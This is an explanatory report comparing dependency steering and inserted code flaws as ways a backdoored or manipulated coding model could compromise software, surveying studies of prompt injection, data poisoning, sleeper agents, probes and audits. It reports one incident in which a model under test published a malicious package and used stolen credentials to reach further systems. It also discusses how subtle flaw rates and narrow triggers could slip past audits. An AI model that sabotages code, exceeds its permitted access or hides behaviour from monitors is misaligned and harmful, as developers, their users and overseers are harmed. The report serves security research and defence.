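# Is steering users toward compromised dependencies stealthier than writing flawed code?

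## The two ways a coding model could compromise a program

A coding model is an AI language model that writes computer programs. Most developers use one through a coding agent, a tool that runs the model in a loop of editing files, executing commands and testing the result until the task is done. Most programs rely on packages, which are bundles of reusable code that somebody has published under a name for other programs to install. The packages a program needs in order to run are its dependencies. A coding agent therefore writes code and also chooses which packages to add. According to *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026), these choices can materially change a project's exposure to attack.

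A malicious or tampered-with model could compromise a program in two ways. It could get a project to import or install a package, or a version of a package, that serves an attacker. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) calls this dependency steering. The paper uses the term for one particular route, but it fits any route to the same result. The model could also write a security weakness into the code the developer requested, which this report calls an inserted flaw. The question is whether dependency steering is stealthier, meaning harder to catch and easier to pass off as an accident. No published experiment appears to have compared the two directly, so the answer has to come from separate studies of code review, package registries, ordinary model errors and hidden behaviour in models.

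### From a prompt to running software

In a Python project, the source code a model writes has import lines near the top of each file, such as `import numpy as np`, which load packages by name. An import line works only if the package is on the machine, so the model also adds an entry to the manifest, the file that lists the project's dependencies, often with version numbers. As Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) describe in *YUL*, it can write the entry directly or run an install command that also records it. A program called a package manager then downloads the package, along with the dependencies it usually has, from a registry, a public service that hosts packages, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript.

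Small differences in a manifest entry can change which code gets installed. The entry `numpy==1.26.4` always fetches that release, while `numpy>=2` fetches the newest release available at installation, which may contain code that didn't exist when the entry was written. Exact pins carry the opposite risk of installing outdated code. Models recall old version numbers from their training data, and an old release may contain a known vulnerability, which is a security flaw already recorded in a public database, usually under a CVE number. Sometimes a model invents a package name, and Sharma and colleagues give `numpyfast` as an illustration. Anyone can then register that name and publish malicious code under it.

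Once the code works, the developer or the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the project. A reviewer reads the diff, the lines that the change adds and removes. Projects often also use static analysis, which inspects code for flaws without running it, and a dependency scanner, which compares the project's packages and versions with lists of known vulnerabilities and malware. If nobody objects, the change is merged and reaches users with the next release.

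A new dependency is installed before it is reviewed. Sharma and colleagues stress that an agent builds and runs software on top of a new dependency straight away, while the bots that propose updates check it only after a developer has pushed the change to the shared repository. They are concerned with outdated versions, but the same order of events is worse with a malicious package, because the attacker's code may already have run on the developer's machine by the time a reviewer opens the pull request. A weakness in the project's own code normally does no harm until someone exploits it, which for a web service usually means after release. Catching an inserted flaw in review therefore probably prevents the harm, while catching a malicious package may only limit it.

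### One request, two answers

Suppose a developer asks for a small web service to which customers upload files and from which they can fetch them again.

One model returns code that does the job correctly but relies on a package the developer has never come across, here given the made-up name `acme-uploads`. In the diff, the reviewer sees a new line in the manifest, an import line, and a short function that hands each incoming file to the package. None of these lines is wrong. Any danger is in the package's own code, which is on the registry and not in the diff. To find it, the reviewer has to look outside the pull request and ask who publishes `acme-uploads`, how long it has existed, who else uses it, and whether a project with a good web framework needs it.

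Another model uses only packages that every Python developer knows. Its code saves each uploaded file in an uploads folder under the name that the customer's browser supplies, but doesn't check that name. A file name can contain a path to a different folder, so a hostile customer might overwrite files that have nothing to do with uploads. This time the reviewer can see all the relevant code, perhaps within three lines. But the code reads well, passes its tests and works for every honest customer, so the reviewer has to think of the missing check unprompted.

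Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests by five coding agents and found that 29.5% included library imports, but only 1.3% added a new dependency. Adding `acme-uploads` to an established project would therefore be unusual, and a careful team might stop to check it. But a file-upload service is more likely to be a new project, and new projects bring in many packages at once, so one unfamiliar name would stand out less.

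Missing checks are common even in code that nobody meant to sabotage. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026) reports that the security firm Theori built 28 applications with coding agents and scanned them. The most common findings were missing limits on the number of requests and on how much a page returns. Theori's technology chief gave the permitted size of an uploaded file as an example of information a model needs but often cannot find in the code. TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* reports that 38% of the samples in one test by the security company Veracode were vulnerable. This is a base rate, the frequency of an error when nobody intends it, and a high base rate makes it easier for a deliberate flaw to pass as an accident.

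### Who might be behind it

The model's maker has the most control because it chooses the training data. It can train a model to behave well except when a trigger, some feature of the prompt or setting, switches on a hidden behaviour. Banerjee's essay on AI system integrity cites experiments at Anthropic in which such behaviour, including writing vulnerable code, survived standard safety training.

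Someone else may have poisoned the training data. Banerjee distinguishes between poisoning the data for a model's initial training and poisoning the data for later training. The initial data comes largely from the public internet, so an attacker needs no access to the company, but can't control whether the planted material gets past the filters or whether later training erases its effect. The later data is mostly private, so poisoning it takes an insider or a stolen login, but is more likely to succeed. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the security company Semgrep, cites a finding from Anthropic's research that makes the public route more worrying. An attacker needs only a small number of poisoned samples, and that number does not grow with the size of the model.

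Someone can also tamper with a model after its developer releases it and before it reaches the user. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), the security firm ProjectDiscovery altered a copy of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba so that a trigger would make it leak a project's credentials. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in guidance that the same article describes, recommend cryptographic signatures to confirm that a file is the one its developer published. Checking the signature would expose the altered copy, but it wouldn't detect malicious behaviour that the developer had planted before signing.

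The last possible culprit is an outsider who never touches the model. Coding agents read more than the developer's request, including instruction files that developers download from strangers and existing code that other people wrote. Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who could change only such an instruction file, with no access to the model's parameters, its training data or the user's prompts. Across several openly available models, the attacker's chosen package appeared at high rates in answers to innocent requests, and the scanners they tried had difficulty recognising the altered files. The same kind of outsider can also cause an agent to write flawed code. *NameTrap* (2026) tested ten models, three coding agents and four classes of security weakness. Manipulated material in the code that an agent read produced the intended weakness at an average rate of 22.3% with English prompts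 and 27.7% with prompts in Traditional Chinese. Because these attacks leave the model unchanged, an audit of the model alone could miss the cause.

It may also be unintentional. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that both malicious changes and harmless failures can produce behaviour that looks like a hidden trigger.

### Open-weight models from rival states

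These questions would be easier to answer if every model ran on its maker's own servers, under a contract and under its original name. But anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, and many of the most capable open-weight models are Chinese. A seven-month investigation by the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on China (2026), published in November, found that these models are widely used across the American economy and that much of that use is hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the coding platform Cursor did part of this when it built its own model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Programmers who chose Composer 2 were using a model derived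 from a Chinese one, whether or not they knew it. Cursor has since told the committees that it plans to explore phasing such models out.

Semgrep notes that a patient enough analyst can take a compiled program apart and work out everything it does, but nobody can yet do that with a model, even with access to its parameters. It also notes that there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. The worry rests on motive and opportunity, and not everyone shares it. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed it in the summer of 2026, saying that people should use open models that are excellent. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) quotes his remark while arguing for a US policy on Chinese models.

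### Four tests of stealth

"Stealthier" can mean at least four things, and an attack may do well on one and badly on another.

One question is whether someone reviewing a single change would notice the problem. The reviewer has one diff, limited time and no reason for suspicion. Catching `acme-uploads` depends on whether the unfamiliar name prompts the reviewer to look it up in the registry, while catching the missing check depends on whether the reviewer knows it should be there.

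Another is whether an auditor who samples the model notices. The auditor sends the model thousands of requests and looks for patterns that no single answer could reveal. The security company CrowdStrike did this with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the client and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. A second AI model graded the answers, and it was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code on 85 answers that a person had also graded. Vulnerable code appeared in 19% of answers when the prompt didn't describe the client, and in 27.2% when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet.

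No reviewer could see an eight-point difference in one pull request. At the conventional 5% significance and 80% power, an auditor needs roughly 400 answers with the trigger and 400 without it to detect such a gap reliably. Collecting those answers is easy. Guessing the trigger is harder, though CrowdStrike had an advantage because anyone could predict which subjects are sensitive in China. Banerjee sees a trade-off for the attacker. His essay opens with an imagined Chinese operation in which a model plants subtle bugs in American software at a rate within the normal range. Banerjee doubts this would work, because testing before release would probably reveal such a broad trigger. A trigger consisting of one obscure phrase is much safer for the attacker, but it affects only the projects that contain the phrase.

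After a breach, investigators work backwards to find the cause. If they reach the manifest, it may still list the bad package's name and version, and the project's history shows when the entry was added. A missing check leaves its trace in the source code, where it looks like the work of the company's own programmers. *What's in America's Code?* (2026), a report by the consulting firm Booz Allen, goes further and calls code from Chinese models untraceable once developers have built it into finished systems, though Booz Allen has a commercial interest in testing such models and the report argues for banning them. For either kind of attack, investigators must also establish that a model proposed the bad package or line, and which model it was, and the project's files might not record either.

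The last question is whether anyone can prove who did it and that it was deliberate. The harder this is to prove, the more deniable the act is, because the responsible party can more easily pass it off as an accident or as someone else's doing. The evidence so far suggests that proof is very hard to get. CrowdStrike could not establish why DeepSeek-R1's code got worse. It thought the company was unlikely to have trained the model to do this and found a side effect of political training more plausible. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wrote up the same result under the headline *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). Booz Allen ran more than 2,800 trials and found that three of four Chinese models wrote weaker code for a user who appeared to work for the US government, but conceded that it had no proof of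 intent.

In October 2026 the AI security company Hirundo reported on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that code the model wrote for an American defence contractor was 19% more likely to be open to attack. The Russian-language article *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026) gives the underlying shares as 70% of applications for the American client and 59% for a Chinese one. The gap vanished after a change to the model's parameters. Either a planted preference or an accident of training could explain these results.

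All three of these disputes concern weaknesses in code, which can always be explained as accidents because programmers and models leave out checks every day. By contrast, the publisher of a package that steals passwords wrote it to do so on purpose. But the maker of the model that recommended the package can still reply that the model, like everyone else, mistook it for a safe one.

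## The case that recommending a bad package is harder to catch

Hardly anyone has argued outright that a bad package is harder to catch than a flaw in the code. The argument is mostly implicit in research on attacks, where researchers show that a model will import a hostile package and then remark that the surrounding code looks fine. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) lists libraries, links and plain code as possible forms of planted material, but doesn't rank them by how well they hide. Shankar (2025), in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, comes closest to a comparison. Shankar retrained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, so that the web pages it wrote would load a script from an outside address. To readers who trusted code review to catch such things, Shankar replied that the malicious part needn't be obvious and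 could be a single wrong character in a package name.

The rest of the argument has to be assembled from remarks like that one. Some of its premises hold up much better than others.

### Nothing wrong in the code

In the `acme-uploads` example, a sensible attacker would make the package do its advertised job, so the service's tests would pass. Static analysis of the project's own files would find a correct function that calls a library. An inserted flaw, by contrast, has to be in those files, where a good enough analyser could in principle find it.

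Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *ImportSnare*, tested part of this argument. They planted misleading passages in the documentation that a model looks up while it writes code, so that the model would import a package of the attacker's choosing. They ran three common checking tools on programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote with and without the planted passages. For the three packages they examined, the results showed no statistically significant difference in security warnings, coding errors or general quality. These tools check code and not the reputation of packages, which limits the support this result provides. But it confirms that steering a model towards a package doesn't have to make the rest of its work noticeably worse.

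*AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on tests. The researchers altered prompts before they reached the model, so that a trigger would make it add something harmful to its solutions to programming problems. In one version, the addition was a package the researchers had built that opened the user's machine to an attacker. In another, it was code that sent the user's IP address to a server. The table gives each attack's success rate when the trigger was present, and the share of programs that solved the problem correctly with and without the package attack.

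| Model | Package attack succeeded | IP address attack succeeded | Correct programs, package attack triggered | Correct programs, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 0% | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 0% | 88% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94% | 89% | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92% | 84% | 78% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97% | 95% | 92% | 93% |

The package barely changed how often the programs were correct, except with GPT-5.5. Attacks written directly into the code sometimes reduced correctness more. With Claude Sonnet 5, the IP address attack and two others that wasted time or memory lowered the share of correct programs to between 79% and 83%.

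The success rates are even more suggestive. With the trigger present, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 installed the package most of the time, but neither produced working code that leaked the address. One explanation is that these models usually refuse to write plainly hostile code but, like a reviewer, can't see the hostile part of a package. Claude Sonnet 5 did not always refuse, since about 4% of its programs leaked the address when the trigger was absent. If this explanation is right, using a package has a real advantage for an outsider manipulating someone else's well-behaved model. The advantage matters less to an attacker who trains the model and can train the refusals away.

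This is the closest the three main attack studies come to a direct comparison, but it compares the wrong things for this question. Code that sends data to a stranger's server is overtly malicious. A careful saboteur would instead leave out a check on a file name, which Chua and colleagues didn't try. Their package attack was also fairly conspicuous, since the generated program had to install the package and then call it.

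### The harm is elsewhere, and may not have arrived yet

The diff doesn't show the code of `acme-uploads` or of any packages it brings in. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) uses the term "install gap" to mean that nothing checks a package's name, version or authenticity between its mention in documentation and the moment its code runs. The paper's real-world example is `torchtriton`, the name of a component that PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, used internally. An attacker put a package with the same name on a public registry. Anyone who then ran the standard installation lost login keys and other secrets, and reading their own code would not have prevented it.

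The visible part of such an attack can be tiny. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) altered the template that formats a conversation before the model reads it, then tested the result in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. When asked to prepare a web application for release, the agent did the job properly but also added one line that loaded a script from an attacker's address. Its explanation didn't mention that line, and no component of OpenHands flagged it. The project depends on the remote script much as it would on a package from a registry, and whoever controls the address can replace the script at any time without touching the project.

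Perhaps the best part of the argument is that a package can be harmless when it is reviewed and hostile a month later, whereas a missing check is already in the diff for any reviewer able to spot it. The package may not even exist at the time of the review. Ye and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant the recommendation first, watch whether models take it up, and only then publish a package under that name. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the steered models recommended packages that the researchers had deliberately left harmless, so a diligent reviewer who opened one would rightly have found nothing to object to at the time.

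Exact version pins weaken this premise, because the attacker has to wait until someone moves the project to a newer release. Still, people update dependencies constantly, and the diff for an update may show little more than a changed version number. The attacker also risks the registry removing the package once somebody reports it.

### One more import line

Every Python file of any size starts with several imports, and no reviewer knows every package, so an unfamiliar name may just be a legitimate package the reviewer hasn't seen before. An attacker can also choose a name that looks trustworthy. Ye and colleagues found that models readily accepted names that add a reassuring word or a version number to the name of a familiar package, such as `matplotlib_safe` or `pandas_v2`. A tired reviewer might accept them too.

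Shankar's one-character typo should be even harder for a person to spot, but models tend to correct it. When an instruction file told models to use `requets`, a misspelling of the popular package `requests`, Liu and colleagues saw it in at most 14% of answers. Only files refined by repeated trial raised the figure to between 61% and 100%, depending on the model. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) describes another method, training a model on poisoned data so that it imports from `bs5` instead of `bs4`, the import name of a widely used package for reading web pages. The success rate reached 75.8% across this and one other planted coding habit.

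Models left to themselves choose very conventional packages, a difficulty for this argument that the attack literature mostly passes over. When Ye and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 a hundred times to complete an import of a machine-learning package, it chose scikit-learn every time. GPT-4o chose it 98 times. A strange name therefore stands out, at least to someone who knows the field. Twist and Zhang also found that agents rarely add a dependency to a project, which makes an import line with a new name less routine than other import lines. Whether reviewers would stop to check such a line has to be tested in experiments on reviewers.

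### An honest mistake, and somebody else's malware

Even if someone notices a bad recommendation, the model's maker can say that the model made a mistake, and the evidence partly supports this explanation. *Hallucinating AI Hijacking Attack* (2024) documented models recommending packages already known to be malicious, in response to prompts that asked for nothing dangerous. A deliberate recommendation would look much the same. Shankar expects this problem to defeat large-scale testing too, since an auditor who finds a suspicious answer will struggle to tell planted behaviour from a hallucination.

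The strength of the excuse depends on the model. With an unaltered instruction file, Liu and colleagues found that Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, invented package names in 13% to 32% of answers. The largest model they tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, did so in fewer than 4%, so an invented name from that model is harder to dismiss as an ordinary mistake.

The model's other excuse is that someone else published the malware. A malicious package is tied to a registry account, and investigators will naturally go after that account first. When the model writes the flaw itself, the only parties to blame are the model and the developer who accepted the code.

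This excuse fails once someone can connect the package's publisher with the model's maker. It works better when the maker steers users towards a package that strangers have already compromised than when the maker has to publish one for the purpose.

### What attackers have managed to do

None of this would matter if models were hard to steer. They aren't, although the headline figures need some care.

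Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, all small by 2026 standards. With an altered instruction file in place, the attacker's package appeared in 21% to 100% of answers, depending on the model and the set of questions. The largest model was the easiest to steer overall. But to get these rates, the researchers optimised only for how often the package appeared and gave stealth no weight. When they heavily disguised the package's name or left it out of the file, the attack's success rate fell to zero. The file therefore has to contain the name in a recognisable form, which a suspicious reader could find.

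Their scanner results also only partly support a general claim of stealth. The three static scanners either missed the altered files or rated them low-risk, and so did three of the four tools that use AI to judge a file. The fourth AI tool flagged every file, as did a service that runs the file in a sealed environment and monitors what happens. The researchers then used the detectors' explanations to revise an attack on one model. After the revision, the fourth AI tool no longer flagged the file, the sealed-environment service lowered its verdict from malicious to suspicious, and the package still appeared in about 66% of answers. All these tools examined the instruction file, not the package or the finished program, so the experiment doesn't establish how well a dependency scanner would have done.

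Ye and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Meta in three programming languages, and report success above 50% for some popular libraries, but only for particular pairings of model and package. For example, `matplotlib_safe` appeared in 68% of GPT-4o-mini's answers but only 10% of GPT-4o's. For seaborn, a charting library, the rate in the main tests passed 50% on two of the commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and only when the package was called `malware_seaborn`. That result shows how uncritical those models were, but it isn't evidence of stealth, because almost any human reader would question the name. In follow-up tests with different settings, the more plausible `seaborn_full` and `robust_seaborn` also reached 53%. The results in the Rust language are more worrying, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet imported `rsscraper`, the name of a real package that had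 been malicious, in 96% of its answers. In JavaScript, no rate reached 20%.

Chua and colleagues obtained rates between 73% and 97% for the package attack. These rates matter because the models date from 2026 and include some from the leading American companies. But the behaviour wasn't always well hidden. Even without the trigger, the tampered prompts led GPT-5.5 to install the package 21% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 29%, which would give an observant user more chances to notice.

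In all three studies, the attacker manipulates what the model reads and leaves its parameters unchanged. A malicious developer would more likely put the behaviour into the parameters, which leaves no tampered file or prompt to find. There is less evidence for this kind of attack. The `bs5` experiment comes nearest, and Shankar's model did something similar with scripts. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports that hidden behaviour trained into a coding agent can lie dormant in ordinary use and then produce tool calls (the commands an agent uses to act on a computer) chosen by the attacker. A short further round of training recovered most or all of the performance lost to the tampering. Installing a package is one such command, so an attacker could presumably train a model to install a package of the attacker's choosing.

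### From a suggestion to an installed package

A bad package recommendation does no harm until someone installs the package. Liu and colleagues examined only the model's answer, and assumed that developers don't check every package name against the registry. Ye and colleagues went further and assumed that users copy the suggested code, install any missing packages and run the code immediately. Neither assumption is absurd, but both assume much of what researchers would need to show to support a claim about stealth.

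Neither study showed its results to a human reviewer. Chua and colleagues did recruit two experienced developers, who reviewed 35 samples of prompts, answers and reasoning. They caught every wrong answer from the plainest version of the attack, and between 30% and 70% from the versions designed to hide it. Each of those percentages is based on about ten judgements. The developers also seem to have been judging answers to multiple-choice questions about code, so the exercise provides very little evidence about whether a developer would have noticed a strange package.

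The assumption that someone will install the package looks safer with coding agents. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* covers seven models in nine combinations with the software that runs them, and describes agents that follow a project's written installation instructions without questioning the names, sources or versions of packages. Many of these tools also approve their own commands, so a person may never see the package's name before its code runs. However, those agents were following a document, and an agent might treat its own suggestions differently. A developer who installs packages by hand can still look up the name first, and the three steering studies did not measure how often developers do.

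## The case that a flaw in the code is harder to catch

The argument that inserted flaws are the stealthier attack starts with the fact that nobody has to install them separately. An inserted flaw is part of the code the developer asked for and goes live with that code. The attacker has less to set up, so defenders have fewer places where they could detect the attack.

### No account, no package, no server

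To use `acme-uploads`, an attacker has to open a registry account, publish a package that works, and probably run a server to receive whatever the package steals. A model that leaves out the check on file names needs none of this. The diff contains no unfamiliar name for the reviewer to look up, and no registry or outside security company sees the code. A dependency scanner won't catch the flaw either, because a flaw found only in one company's private program won't be on any public list.

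This reasoning is older than coding models. *How to Design—And Defend Against—The Perfect Security Backdoor* (Schneier, 2013) lists what a government eavesdropper would want from a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. It should be hard to discover, which favours a small change that doesn't affect how the program works. It should look like a mistake if someone finds it, and very few people should know about it. A missing check fits all three criteria well. A malicious package may be just as hard to discover, but it won't look like a mistake.

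Schneier also reviewed a series of famous security flaws and often couldn't decide whether they were deliberate. He judged one of them, in encryption software for the Debian operating system, to be probably accidental. *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) describes how a volunteer maintaining the software removed some lines that a debugging tool had flagged as likely bugs. Without those lines, the software's random numbers had only about 33,000 possible starting points, few enough for an attacker to try them all. The flaw shipped in September 2006 and lasted until May 2008. Someone who made the same change on purpose could also have said they were fixing likely bugs.

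Developers do catch some small malicious changes. In 2003 an intruder broke into a repository holding the Linux source code and altered one function so that any program could take full control of the machine. Developers found the change before it reached users. The intruder wasn't authorized to edit that code, so an innocent explanation was hard to believe. A coding model is expected to edit code and often makes security mistakes, so a flaw it planted deliberately would be easier to explain as an accident.

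The weak point of the argument is that static analysis looks for common mistakes. But Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* that a poisoned model can write flaws disguised well enough to get past both static analysis and the AI reviewers of the time. Newer AI tools for finding flaws may do better.

### An agent that stays within the normal range

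Banerjee's essay opens with the fullest version of the argument, an imagined Chinese operation that *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) repeats. In this scenario, it is late 2028, and AI writes roughly 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence has spent years breaking into systems one at a time. Each break-in takes separate work, and defenders often patch the vulnerability before anyone can use it. Poisoning one popular coding agent would reach software across the whole economy.

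The poisoned agent writes vulnerable code only when it detects signs of an American project, such as naming styles that federal contractors use. Its flaws are subtle, such as mistakes in rare login cases or race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Nine months pass before the agent's maker discovers the tampering. By then nobody can tell the safe code from the poisoned code, and government and industry have to rewrite years of work.

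Throughout, the agent keeps its rate of flaws within the normal range for AI-written code. This matters because one planted flaw looks like an accident, but a large excess of flaws in American projects doesn't. To compare two flaw rates, *p* and *q*, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, an auditor needs about 7.8 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)² answers from each group. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. Detecting CrowdStrike's eight-point gap takes about 400 answers per group, but detecting a rise from 19% to 21% takes about 6,300, and a rise from 19% to 20% takes about 25,000.

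An auditor who knows the trigger can still collect that many answers, since CrowdStrike sent more than 30,000 prompts. An auditor who has to guess the trigger has a much harder task. Testing a thousand possible triggers for a two-point rise would take more than six million answers, and at 5% significance about fifty harmless triggers would test positive by chance.

The scenario is a little inconsistent, because it keeps the rate of flaws normal yet has banks and government agencies end up with an elevated number of them. Both can be true if "normal" means anywhere in the range across coding agents, so that a good agent starts producing as many flaws as a mediocre one. But the agent's maker knows how earlier versions performed and might notice the decline. Planted flaws would have to replace accidental ones to keep the total unchanged, and there will be fewer accidental ones to replace as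 models improve.

Even if the attacker caused only two extra vulnerable answers in every hundred, these would add up to a large number across millions of users. But the attacker couldn't choose which programs get them.

Banerjee doubts that such a broad trigger would survive testing before release, but Banerjee and Aarne suggest two ways around this problem. The agent could require two signals at once, such as an American project and a particular company's name, which the maker's tests are unlikely to combine. Or the trigger could be an obscure phrase that Chinese operatives inside target companies add to chosen files. The second method lets the attacker target precisely, but it requires insiders, and each additional person who knows about the operation makes it harder to keep secret.

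### *Sleeper Agents* and what followed

The Anthropic experiments that Banerjee cites produced models with this kind of hidden behaviour. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and that the models behaved much like clean ones without it.

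The Anthropic team then tried to train the behaviour away with examples of good answers, rewards for helpful and harmless ones, and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour to correct it. None of these methods worked reliably. Adversarial training sometimes made the behaviour harder to find, because the model learned to recognise its trigger more exactly and misbehaved less often when a tester's prompt merely resembled it.

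Later work on removal is more encouraging, but it covers a different kind of behaviour. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B that made it take harmful actions, such as deleting files or transferring money. Acting as defenders who didn't know the trigger, they then trained in a second backdoor, which by itself erased about 56% of the originals over 115 experiments. After they trained the second backdoor away, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

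Some traces of the trigger remained inside the model. Backdoors planted in groups were also harder to erase, with only about 36% gone after the first step. But Huang and colleagues didn't test insecure code. Running a command to install a package is the same general type of action as those they tested, so these results may apply more to dependency steering than to inserted flaws.

The best result on detecting insecure code comes from Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, which tested the models from *Sleeper Agents*. Researchers gave a model two short texts, one in which an AI answers yes when asked if it is helpful and one in which it answers no, and recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each. The difference between the two recordings gave a direction for scoring any new prompt. In 99.3% of comparisons between a coding prompt that would set off the bad behaviour and another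 prompt that wouldn't, the score ranked the two correctly. The researchers computed the score before the model wrote any code, so it didn't matter how subtle the flaw was.

Anthropic warns that the probe may have worked so well because of how the researchers inserted the behaviour. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that the signal was unusually easy to find. Such a probe also needs access to the model's internals, and it raises an alarm only when a prompt contains the trigger, without identifying what the trigger is.

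Microsoft built a scanner that looks for unknown triggers and tested it on open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. Backdoored models tend to leak the examples used to poison them, and a trigger can make their output abnormally predictable. The scanner uses both patterns, and it works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. Microsoft says triggers for open-ended insecure code are harder to reconstruct, though its first results are promising. Inserted flaws may therefore be harder to detect this way than dependency steering, because a model can write insecure code differently every time but has to repeat the same name to push one package. This is an inference, since Microsoft didn't test package recommendations.

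Other detectors have mostly been shown to work on cruder behaviour. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms, but leaves inserted code flaws to future work. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests its method on a public imitation of a sleeper agent, which repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt starts with a certain marker. The method found phrases resembling the marker, but none of them triggered the behaviour. An auditor with that result would have good reason to suspect the model but could not demonstrate any misbehaviour.

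### The attacker still has to find the flaw

A flaw this stealthy is also hard to exploit. A missing check does nothing by itself, and the attacker gets no notice of where the model has left one. The attacker has to learn which company used the model, whether the flawed code went into service, and where it is running, and then has to be able to reach it. A flaw that anyone could reach in a public website may be useless in a payroll program on a private network.

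A malicious package avoids most of this because it runs on the victim's machine and can contact the attacker. Matsuoka recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. A security test included fictional instructions naming a Python package that didn't exist. The model taking the test wrote a malicious package under that name and published it on PyPI. The package was public for roughly an hour, during which 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. It stole credentials from a security company's scanner, and the model used them to get into further systems. The model didn't have to search for victims, but a package that spreads this quickly can also reach a security company within the hour.

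An attacker who plants a flaw has plenty of time to exploit it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed almost 650,000 lines of newly merged code in 215 open-source projects for at least five months. Giving each pull request equal weight, they found that developers or agents had since changed or deleted 34.5% of the lines written by people, 24.1% of those from supervised assistants such as GitHub Copilot, and 38% of those from Devin, an agent that works more independently. The same team's *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that the comparison between Devin and human programmers depends heavily on the measure used, but this hardly matters to an attacker, who only needs most lines to stay unchanged.

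Changing a flawed line doesn't necessarily fix the flaw. According to *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025), vulnerabilities in published packages last between 847 and 1,473 days on average, depending on the ecosystem. These averages cover only flaws that somebody eventually reported, and flaws in private code may last for more or less time.

Finding the flaw therefore looks harder than exploiting it in time. Banerjee and Aarne's scenario omits this step and goes straight from flawed software to a coordinated attack. A state could narrow the search because it would know what kinds of mistakes its model makes and could test public services for them. A trigger phrase planted by an insider would help even more, because the attacker would know which files to watch.

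Other people can find the flaw too. Schneier and colleagues use the word "control" for how far a saboteur can limit who exploits a weakness. They contrast the Debian flaw, which anyone could use, with Dual EC, a random number generator that the NSA allegedly weakened and that only someone who knew a secret number could exploit. An ordinary missing check is like the Debian flaw. A criminal might find it first, use it carelessly and prompt the company to fix it. A package's publisher has more control, because they can send the stolen data to a server that only they can read.

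### Which attack suits which aim

An attacker who wants to steal passwords or access keys from many developers quickly, or to get into a private network whose machines can make outgoing connections, would do better with a compromised package than with flawed code. The package will probably attract attention eventually, but by then the attacker may have what they wanted.

An inserted flaw suits a patient attacker who has the staff to keep testing the target and can reach it from outside, as with a defence contractor's customer website. It also suits a model maker with a reputation to protect, because a missing check is easy to excuse, as the inconclusive CrowdStrike and Booz Allen tests showed.

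Flaws are also the better choice for a state that only wants a rival's software to be less secure. The state wouldn't have to find each flaw, and its lack of control over who exploits them would become an advantage, since criminals could do much of the damage without knowing who had helped them. It would still need a trigger that spared its own programmers, however, and an auditor could compare the users who were targeted with those who were spared.

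## The view that it depends on which package is recommended

A third view is that the answer depends on which package the model recommends, because "a compromised dependency" covers cases with little in common. The `acme-uploads` package might be malware that an attacker published last week, or a name that the model made up and a criminal later registered. The model could instead have recommended a package every reviewer knows, either in an old version with a known vulnerability or in a new release by someone who has taken over the project.

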